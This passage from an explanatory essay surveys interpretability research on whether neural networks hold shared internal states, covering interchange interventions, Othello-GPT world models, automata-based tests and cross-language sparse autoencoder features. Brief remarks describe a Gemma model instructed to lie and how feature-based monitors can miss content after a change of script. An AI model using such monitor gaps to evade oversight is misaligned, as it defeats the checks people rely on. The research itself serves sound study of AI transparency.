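A stricter version uses a task for which researchers have written out an algorithm, so they know the right result in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. With "A A, B C" as the base and "D E, F F" as the source, the answer to each is "no" because exactly one pair matches. If an internal state records whether the left pair matches, copying that state from the source to the base should make the network behave as if neither pair matched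 and answer "yes". The test is convincing because the network couldn't get this answer by repeating either original one.

*PLOT* (2026) describes the usual score as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. This score needs a baseline too, because guessing would score about 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task.

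Interventions can lead to a different conclusion from correlation. In Jayabahu's experiments, the probe that read the truth better sometimes had less effect on behaviour. When its direction was added to one layer of a Gemma model instructed to lie, the share of true answers to rivals ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 when the secret bit was 1. With the direction of the probe trained only on allies, the share ranged from 0.16 to 0.93.

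The number of activations the researcher copies limits what the test can show. Copying every activation in a layer makes the network give the source's answer, which isn't evidence about fear. Copying a single value gives the later layers only a number, so a value of 0.8 has the same effect on a given base whether it came from a French sentence or an English one. To learn whether the network uses the feature in the same way across inputs, the researcher has to vary the base as well as the source.

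A feature may also affect more than its label suggests. Mueller and colleagues found that most of their sparse autoencoder features correlated with only one concept, then steered the model with the best feature for each concept. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. The average ratio was below 1 for every type of autoencoder they compared, so the side effects together usually exceeded the intended effect. Since the total covers several concepts, each side effect could still be smaller than the intended one. A monitor that reads such a feature might work well even if steering with it would control the model poorly.

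*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) says that researchers use interchange interventions "to determine the content of a representation". This is reasonable if "content" means the information that later layers use, but too strong if it means what the state is about, because a component that only relays information would pass the same test.

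### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) combined several of these methods in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, which turns some of Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts into four tests. They applied the tests to image networks, using pictures from 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline.

| Test | What the network should do | Result |
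|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change its label when the defining property changes and nothing else does | Passed, about 98 per cent correct |
| Token of a type | Encode "vertical" so that one probe finds it in combinations it never saw in training | Mostly passed |
| Modular | Keep "oval" intact when researchers remove "vertical" | Mostly passed |
| Causal | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when researchers remove layout | Failed |

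For the first test, Lovering and Pavlick also added a misleading cue. They gave each class its own colour in 99 per cent of the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which colour no longer matched the class. Networks with earlier training on other images chose the right class about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. Even when class and colour matched in every training picture, these networks used shape rather than colour about half the time. Shape and colour predicted the class equally well in those pictures, so the reliance on shape must have come from something else, probably the earlier training.

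The failure on the causal test is harder to interpret. Probes could no longer find the layout after the researchers removed it, yet the networks' labels still depended on it. The networks may have used a separate state for the whole combination "dax". Or the removal may have been incomplete, because it deleted only one direction and relied on iterative null space projection, the linear method that Harding criticised. Deleting more directions damaged every concept. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they can't tell whether the network or the removal tool failed, because they tested both together.

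### Maps that fit any algorithm

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Before swapping a state, researchers need a map that identifies which part of the activations corresponds to a step in the algorithm. They usually train this map to make the swaps work and require it to be linear, so that each step corresponds to a set of directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this restriction.

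They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and it must be possible to produce any of the possible outputs by setting the activations of any one layer. The steps of the algorithm must also fit the order of the network's layers. The result holds roughly because the activations identify the input, so the map can recover it, compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that lead to the right output. The match then comes from the map rather than the network, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the network.

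The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 per cent even for untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only for a fully trained model.

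When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general state in the model. Testing on new names is a practical check because a real state for the order of the names should work for names that weren't in the training set. Another check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search finds the algorithm there too, finding it in a trained network does not show that the trained network uses it.

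Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear state for a step of an algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the step a researcher was looking for. In one of its tests, a more flexible kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

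## Do networks use one state for one situation reached by different routes?

In a small artificial world, such as a board game, a program can calculate the true state after any series of moves, whereas a person has to judge that footsteps outside a door and "Elle avait peur" ("She was afraid") both involve fear. Researchers can therefore find two series of moves that lead to the same state and test whether a network handles them alike. If we can infer a shared internal state from orderly behaviour, as in the systematicity argument, networks that play such games correctly should have one.

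### One board, two move orders

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Black plays C5, White plays C6 and Black plays D6. The disc on D5 changes colour on every move and ends up black. The same happens if Black plays D6 first and C5 last. Both orders produce the same board, so White has the same two legal replies, C4 and E6.

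Othello-GPT, which Yetman uses as evidence against memorisation, receives only the list of moves. To test whether it also tracks the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with an extra non-linear layer were wrong for only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with about 25 per cent for a network with random weights.

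*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. The probe's poor result on a network with random weights makes this less likely, though an untrained network may also hold the moves in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported stronger evidence in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent with the old labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. No weighted sum of "mine" and "Black's turn" gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe for "black"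 can fail even when the network has all the information needed to determine the disc's colour. A researcher who probed only for "black" might have concluded that the network had no linear feature for the disc's colour.

Results from other networks and tools are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. But a research report cited in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT. Since linear probes can read the board, this looks like another case of autoencoders missing something the network represents.

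### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data could have contained them.

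Nanda and colleagues got similar results by steering with the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square. Doing this at every layer reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The same directions worked in 1,000 test games with different histories, as they should if each square has a shared state. However, they didn't compare pairs of histories that led to the same board.

Editing the state at one layer was often not enough. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, and they had to repeat the edit at later layers to make it last. The later layers evidently used other information about the disc, so the direction in any one layer didn't determine its colour alone.

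Othello-GPT also seems to have more than one way to get from the moves played to its prediction. Yetman notes that late in a game, it often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern when they required only the squares that make each move legal. But when they edited the network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 positions from the second half of the game, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has simpler routes for late positions and also uses the board.

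### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This leaves open how the network updates the board. A person would replay the game, flipping the trapped discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't replay a whole game this way.

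A 2024 investigation instead found many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of them. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network moves its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. If the move trapped discs only in another direction, the rule is wrong and other rules have to correct it.

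Kumar and colleagues treat these rules as evidence that the network never learned the general rules of Othello, which may be too strong a conclusion. An ordinary Othello program also checks one line of squares after another, and if it ran all the checks at once, its internals would look like a large collection of local rules. To establish that the network lacks a general procedure, researchers would have to show that its rules are inconsistent, for example that it handles a line correctly in one corner of the board and incorrectly in another.

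A network that uses local rules could also have a shared state. Different move orders might trigger different rules that all add to the same direction for "D5 is mine". Later layers could then use this direction without information about which rules contributed to it. Similarly, the pedestrian might see a crash or hear a cry through separate processes in the eyes and ears, and still form the same belief that someone is hurt. But the rules make mistakes more likely after some move orders than others, so a few tests of the board direction may not show whether the network handles *every* route to a board in the same way.

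### A test from the theory of automata

Researchers can also test this without looking inside the network. A deterministic finite automaton is a system with a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Othello is one, since the board and the player to move determine what each move does. Write C(h) for the set of all legal continuations of a history h. If two histories h₁ and h₂ reach the same state, everything that happens afterwards depends on that state alone, so

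C(h₁) = C(h₂)

The converse holds if the automaton has no unnecessary states. Two states with the same legal continuations could be merged, so two histories that reach different states must have at least one continuation that is legal after only one of them. This is the main idea of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned into a test for neural networks in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They replace C(h) with the continuations in which the network gives every step more than a negligible probability.

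For example, a lift in a five-floor building starts on floor 1 and can go up (U) or down (D) one floor at a time. The histories UUD and UDU both end on floor 2. If a network trained on lists of such moves allows UUU after UUD but not after UDU, it has failed to treat the two histories alike, and the pair scores 0. The network's *compression precision* is the share of pairs ending on the same floor for which it allows the same continuations.

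The history UU ends on floor 3, and UDU ends on floor 2. The lift can go up or down from either floor, so we need to look beyond the next move to tell whether the network distinguishes them. Within four moves, the shortest continuations that are legal from floor 3 but not from floor 2 are DD, UDDD and DUDD. Suppose the network allows DD after UU but not after UDU, and treats the two histories the same for UDDD and DUDD. Its *distinction recall* for this pair is 1/3, because it finds one of the three real differences. Suppose it also allows UUU after UU but not after UDU, although UUU after UU would take the lift to floor 6. Its *distinction precision* is then 1/2, because only DD is a real difference among the two continuations it uses to separate the histories.

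A network that has learned almost nothing can score very high on the usual test, which checks only whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A network that always chose a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because a column is rarely full. Its distinction recall would be 0, because it gives the same probabilities whatever moves came before.

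### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger test on the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on lists of directions between two intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and another from random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

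| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest after random changes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97 per cent of the time, but it rarely treated two routes to the same place alike.

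In the most informative case, a network trained on random walks, a linear probe could read the current intersection from the last layer 99 per cent of the time. The activations after most of the different routes to an intersection must therefore have something in common. Yet for half of the states, the network allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. So even if a probe can read the same state after every route, that state may not determine what the network does next.

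However, the test is strict, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the network has separate states for half of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and scored the pair 0 if the network allowed even one turn after one route but not the other. Suppose each continuation has 40 turns and the network treats any one turn consistently 99.9 per cent of the time. If the turns are independent, only 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent, of pairs would pass. When the researchers looked just one turn ahead, the random-walk network scored 100 per cent.

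The researchers do have evidence that the network's errors had a pattern that random slips don't explain. They reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they instead introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different verdicts on the same further clue. The models tested are now old, and the scores depend on written answers, which may not reflect everything the models could work out.

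### What a network assumes when it learns something new

A network might treat two histories alike when it plays a game and still treat them differently when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in four steps:

1. Assign each Othello board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train a network that already predicts Othello moves on a small number of games with these labels.
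3. See which labels it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat this with new random labels.

If the network relies on the board, it should give two histories the same label whenever they reach the same board, whatever labels the researchers chose. It should not consistently give the same label to histories that reach different boards. The researchers scored both tendencies from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1, for a perfect one.

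After learning to play Othello, a transformer (the type of network used in language models) scored 0.70 for giving the same label to the same board. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71, so learning Othello gave no advantage on this measure. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at separating different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Prior training raised a simpler recurrent network's score for treating equal boards alike from 0.23 to 0.63, but it also made that network worse at separating different boards.

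The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by their legal next moves. Two boards that allowed the same moves were more likely to get the same label than two that allowed different moves. When the researchers trained networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In the lift example, a network that worked this way would group floors 2, 3 and 4 together, because the lift can go up or down from each. Many histories would lead to the same state, but that state would represent "can go either way" instead of a particular floor.

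The same study trained a transformer on the paths of planets around simulated stars, and the transformer predicted their positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law of gravity. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

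This is evidence against one shared state for the quantities in Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network had no stable states at all. Someone can predict where a planet will be next from its earlier positions, as Kepler did, without calculating a force. The further training may also have favoured shortcuts that the network didn't use for its original task. The results show that a network can be very good at one task even when the state a researcher expects isn't readily available for another.

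### The same picture, organised differently

Kumar and colleagues make a more general claim, the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. They suggest that ordinary training tends to split what should be one concept into several mechanisms and to mix these with unrelated ones. Their ideal is a network that represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. A small network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to produce the same picture by gradient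 descent, the usual training method. The two pictures looked identical.

The skull is nearly symmetrical, so pixels on the left and right offer two routes to the same result. One simple way to treat both sides alike is to calculate

g(x) = exp(−x²)

where x is the horizontal distance from the middle. Since g(x) = g(−x), any later unit that depends on x only through g must give the same value on both sides. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones. In the copy, the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the output layer, which suggests that it had learned each side separately.

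The difference mattered when the researchers changed individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, changing one could open the mouth or close one eye while leaving a recognisable skull. In the copy, it usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also considered whether the copy had a tidy organisation that would show up only in the right combination of neurons. They tried other combinations, and moved the weights in random directions, but didn't find one.

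This example shows that matching outputs don't guarantee matching organisation, even when researchers can check every pixel. It is much weaker evidence about how often large networks are fractured. The copy was trained to produce only one picture, so its training did little to favour learning anything that would help it draw other skulls. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might become more unified. The Picbreeder network also developed very differently, with people selecting symmetrical shapes long before a skull appeared.

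Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. It may have had separate ways of adding stationery and animals, or it may have had one way of adding but misread the numbers in the sentence about animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they note that it could have had either a unified method or more separate methods that worked.

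### When orderly behaviour is evidence of a shared state

The skull example shows that we cannot generally infer a shared state from orderly behaviour. The inference can still be reasonable in particular cases, and a comparison of two versions of Othello-GPT suggests what makes it reasonable. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 test to one version trained on random legal games and another trained on championship games.

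| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The version trained on random games made illegal moves 0.01 per cent of the time, and the version trained on championship games about 5 per cent. The random-game version almost always treated two move orders to the same board alike, and it is the one in which Nanda and colleagues found and edited the linear board. Its behaviour, the probes and the interventions are all evidence that it represents the squares of the board the same way whatever the move order, at least when choosing legal moves. The 2025 results show that this may not hold for learning new tasks.

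The championship version scored 0 for compression. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, it completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the other version. In Manhattan, too, the network trained on random walks recovered more of the map than those trained on shortest routes. A network trained only on sensible games or efficient routes can rely on separate habits. Random training brings it to the same state in many more ways, and each would need another habit, as with the pedestrian.

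But some of the championship version's failures may not be mistakes in the task it was trained on. It learned to predict strong players' moves, and the order of earlier moves may contain clues about their plans even when the board is the same. Only the random-game version had a task that depended on the current board alone. The championship version also saw far fewer games, and the researchers tested it on boards from random play, which would have been unfamiliar.

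Language models are more like the championship version because, even when two passages describe the same situation, their wording helps to predict how each writer will continue. Tracking the wording is therefore useful for prediction even if the model also has a shared state for the situation. A model that replies differently to two descriptions of the same situation may still have this shared state, so researchers need to test separately for the part of the activity that stays the same and the part that changes with the wording.

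## Do features survive a change of language, script, wording or medium?

To test features on ordinary text, which has no board state to check a network against, researchers can write the same sentence in another alphabet, translate it, reword it or replace it with a picture, and see which features stay active. Each change removes different surface patterns, so a feature may stay active after one change but not another.

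### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts between them without loss. "Pas spava" and "Пас спава" both mean "the dog is sleeping", and a Serbian speaker would pronounce them the same way, but a language model splits them into tokens with none in common. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used the two scripts to change how a sentence looks while keeping its words and meaning.

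Karne took 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each and an unrelated sentence to go with each, and had software translate them all from English into Serbian. The models were five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each sentence, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) listed the features active on the last token. Karne compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the share of all the listed features that are on both. The averages over all models were:

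| Pair of texts | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The same sentence in two scripts had about twice the feature overlap of two unrelated sentences. On average, rewording a sentence changed its features slightly more than switching its script did.

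The likely reason is that a change of script leaves every word in place. If the model has learned that "pas" ("dog") and "пас" are the same word, a feature for that word will be active on both spellings. A paraphrase might be "Kuče drema" ("the pup is dozing"), which doesn't contain the word at all. A feature can therefore survive a change of script by tracking a single Serbian word rather than the concept of a dog. Paraphrases also seldom mean exactly the same as the original, so some features may have changed because the meaning did. When Karne used a separate model built to measure similarity of meaning, the same sentence in two scripts scored higher than a sentence and its paraphrase.

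Changing script and wording together gives better evidence that some features follow meaning. A sentence in Latin script and its paraphrase in Cyrillic had a feature overlap of 0.47, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Karne adds that such pairs rarely appear together in training text, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The result doesn't fully rule out that the shared features respond to single words, because a paraphrase usually keeps a few of the original's words.

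The averages hide a large difference between small and large models. The figures below average the two scripts, or the two directions of comparison:

| Pair of Serbian texts | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
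| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script altered the features more than paraphrasing did. Paraphrasing had the larger effect only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. The smallest model's overlap of 0.50 between scripts means little, because unrelated sentences had an overlap of 0.42. The difference between these two overlaps grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest.

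The smallest model also seems to have features for the script itself, since unrelated sentences had more in common when they shared a script (0.48 versus 0.42). This difference disappeared in the largest model.

Larger models were more sensitive to wording, perhaps because they have finer-grained features that distinguish paraphrases. Karne suggests that this sensitivity cancels out their better handling of scripts, which would explain why the overlap stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 at every size when both script and wording changed. The study includes no interventions, so it can't show whether the models used the shared features.

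### Stable sets and unreliable labels

A larger follow-up, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 29 per cent of the Serbian ones. Averaged over all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the similarity was 0.73 after a change of script, 0.66 after an English paraphrase and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. If each text activated 100 features, the two texts in a pair would share about 84 after a change of script, 80 after a paraphrase and 67 between Serbian and Russian.

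The hardest comparison was between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording. Their overlap averaged 0.34 across all layers and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, while unrelated English and Russian sentences averaged 0.13. Some of the overlap may come from style rather than meaning. The sentences came from news, textbooks and travel guides, and Karne matched the unrelated sentences for language and length but not for source. A feature for travel-guide prose would therefore count as shared meaning.

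Karne then tested whether individual features matched their labels:

1. Find a feature that is active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.
2. Look up its automatic label on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, and keep the feature only if the label describes content rather than form.
3. Run the model on other versions of the same sentence.
4. Count a miss whenever the feature is inactive.

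The table gives the percentage of misses at the four layers for which labels were available, out of 62 layers in the model.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Unrelated English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 78.5 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 81.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 94.0 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 94.7 |

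At layer 53, the features missed 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases and an average of 30.1 per cent of the Serbian versions. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian, which a researcher could not have predicted from the label.

The factor of four probably exaggerates the problem, because Karne chose features that were already active in English and Russian. Features chosen for being active in Serbian might have missed more of the English sentences. But this choice can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, since neither was used to choose the features. Russian uses Cyrillic letters, so if anything the choice should have favoured Cyrillic Serbian, yet the features missed it more often. Karne attributes this to the model having seen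 less Cyrillic Serbian in training. English makes up about 45 per cent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and Serbian about 0.2 per cent. Serbian websites also use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic.

The set of active features can therefore be fairly stable even if particular features are unreliable. Jaccard similarity measures how much of the set survives, but a monitor usually depends on one or a few features. If 84 of 100 features survive a change of script, the feature labelled "violent threats" may be one of the 16 that don't. A stable set also doesn't show that any label is correct, because a mislabelled feature can survive too.

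The misses don't show that all these labels were wrong either. When choosing features, Karne checked that each label described some kind of content, but didn't check that the content appeared in the sentence. A miss directly shows that the feature responded to one version of a sentence and not to another. "Olympic athletes" may still be the best short description of what activates that feature in English.

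### A feature for living rooms

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a more extreme case in another Gemma model. One SAE feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (a random guess scores 0.5). When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64.

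They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Tests in English alone would have supported the feature's label, much as texts that all contain the word "watermelon" support labeling a feature "watermelon".

But the researchers had picked this feature because it was good at detecting an English phrase, which favours features that track that wording. The network might have another feature for living rooms in any language, and this experiment wouldn't have found it.

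The same study tested probes on eight kinds of shifted data. Three changed the language, three altered how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Across these tests, probes built from SAE features often did worse than ordinary probes trained directly on the activations. The activations evidently contained information that survived the changes better than the chosen SAE features did, so the network may still connect French and English phrases even when an SAE feature fails in French.

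Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes failed because they included irrelevant features. For the living-room task, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the most relevant one. This raised the AUROC on French by 0.024, so most of the failure came from the relevant feature itself.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammar provides another test of whether features survive a change of language, because languages mark the same distinction in different ways. English usually marks a plural noun with "-s", German may change a vowel, and Turkish adds "-lar" or "-ler". A feature that activates on plurals in all three languages can't be detecting just one ending.

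Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English text, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers designed it for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as tense in German, using activations from the middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected each probe's score:

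effect ≈ slope of the score × change in the feature's activation

The slope measures how fast the score changes when the feature's activation changes slightly. For every probe, the researchers kept the 32 features with the largest effects and compared them across languages. For a given concept, up to half of the features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so it doesn't seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training.

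To test whether the probes depended on the shared features, the researchers removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small group of features shared across languages accounted for most of the drop.

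This shows that the researchers' probes relied on shared features, but the model may produce its own text in another way. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also steered Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one shared feature for each concept and set it to an artificial value. This often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and it rarely changed the other grammatical properties they measured.

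Steering failed for some concepts, though, and sometimes produced nonsense. The researchers had to tune the strength separately for different concepts and languages, and often needed values larger than any the model would reach by itself. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The results are good evidence that a model can use the same feature for several languages, but weaker evidence that it normally uses the feature in the same way for each.

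Some of the shared features were also not specific to one concept. The lists for masculine gender and singular number had 40.6 per cent of their features in common, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent for pairs of concepts. The French pronoun "il" is both masculine and singular, so a feature's response to it doesn't show which of the two the feature tracks. Even a perfect grammatical feature would be only partly abstract, since "plural" is a property of words rather than of what they refer to.

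### Opposites in several languages

Meaning can be easier to distinguish from language when a model has to do something with a word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of a word such as "small". They used attribution graphs, which trace the chain of features from a prompt to the model's answer. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits (groups of features that work together).

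The task has three parts: the word, what to do with it and the language of the answer. If the model handles each part separately, researchers should be able to change one without disturbing the others. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" should make the model answer with a synonym of "small", still in the original language. Replacing "small" with "hot" should change the word but not what the model does with it. Lindsey and colleagues made both of these swaps and also swapped the language, and all three kinds worked well. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, some swaps needed about four times the usual activation, so these interventions, like Brinkmann and colleagues' steering, could go beyond what the model does by itself.

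Features tied to one language were mostly near the input and output, while those shared between languages were mostly in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more shared features than smaller models did. Similarly, larger Gemma models had more feature overlap between Serbian scripts.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in other models. Using a relative of the SAE that spans several layers, it finds that models process equivalent questions in different languages through consistent circuits. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers could make a model answer in another language. This suggests that the output language is largely determined in late layers, after shared features have determined the content of the answer.

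A fear feature in the middle layers might respond to both "She was terrified" and "Elle avait peur", while features in the early and late layers respond to only one of them. This is because early layers have to recognise the words, and late layers have to produce words in a particular language. A researcher who tested only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network has no fear feature shared by both languages.

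### Similar features that aren't interchangeable

If a model uses the same feature in the same way for two languages, swapping the feature's value between them should make little difference. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this in five models with school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It uses only problems with valid written reasoning in all six languages.

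The researchers trained two SAEs at each layer they chose. One was ordinary. The other had an extra training goal, which was to give similar feature activations to reasoning about the same problem in different languages. They then ran a model on its reasoning in one language, replaced the values of shared features with values from another language, and measured how much its output changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the swap, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

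p × log₂(p / q)

Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "15" a probability of 0.1. The divergence is 0 if a swap changes nothing and about 0.53 bits if it makes the two equally likely.

The extra training increased the similarity between languages at nearly every layer, but it didn't consistently make the features more interchangeable. The benefit grew from layer to layer in a Qwen model, varied between layers in Llama and Phi, and was absent in Gemma, where the languages were already very similar and there was little to gain.

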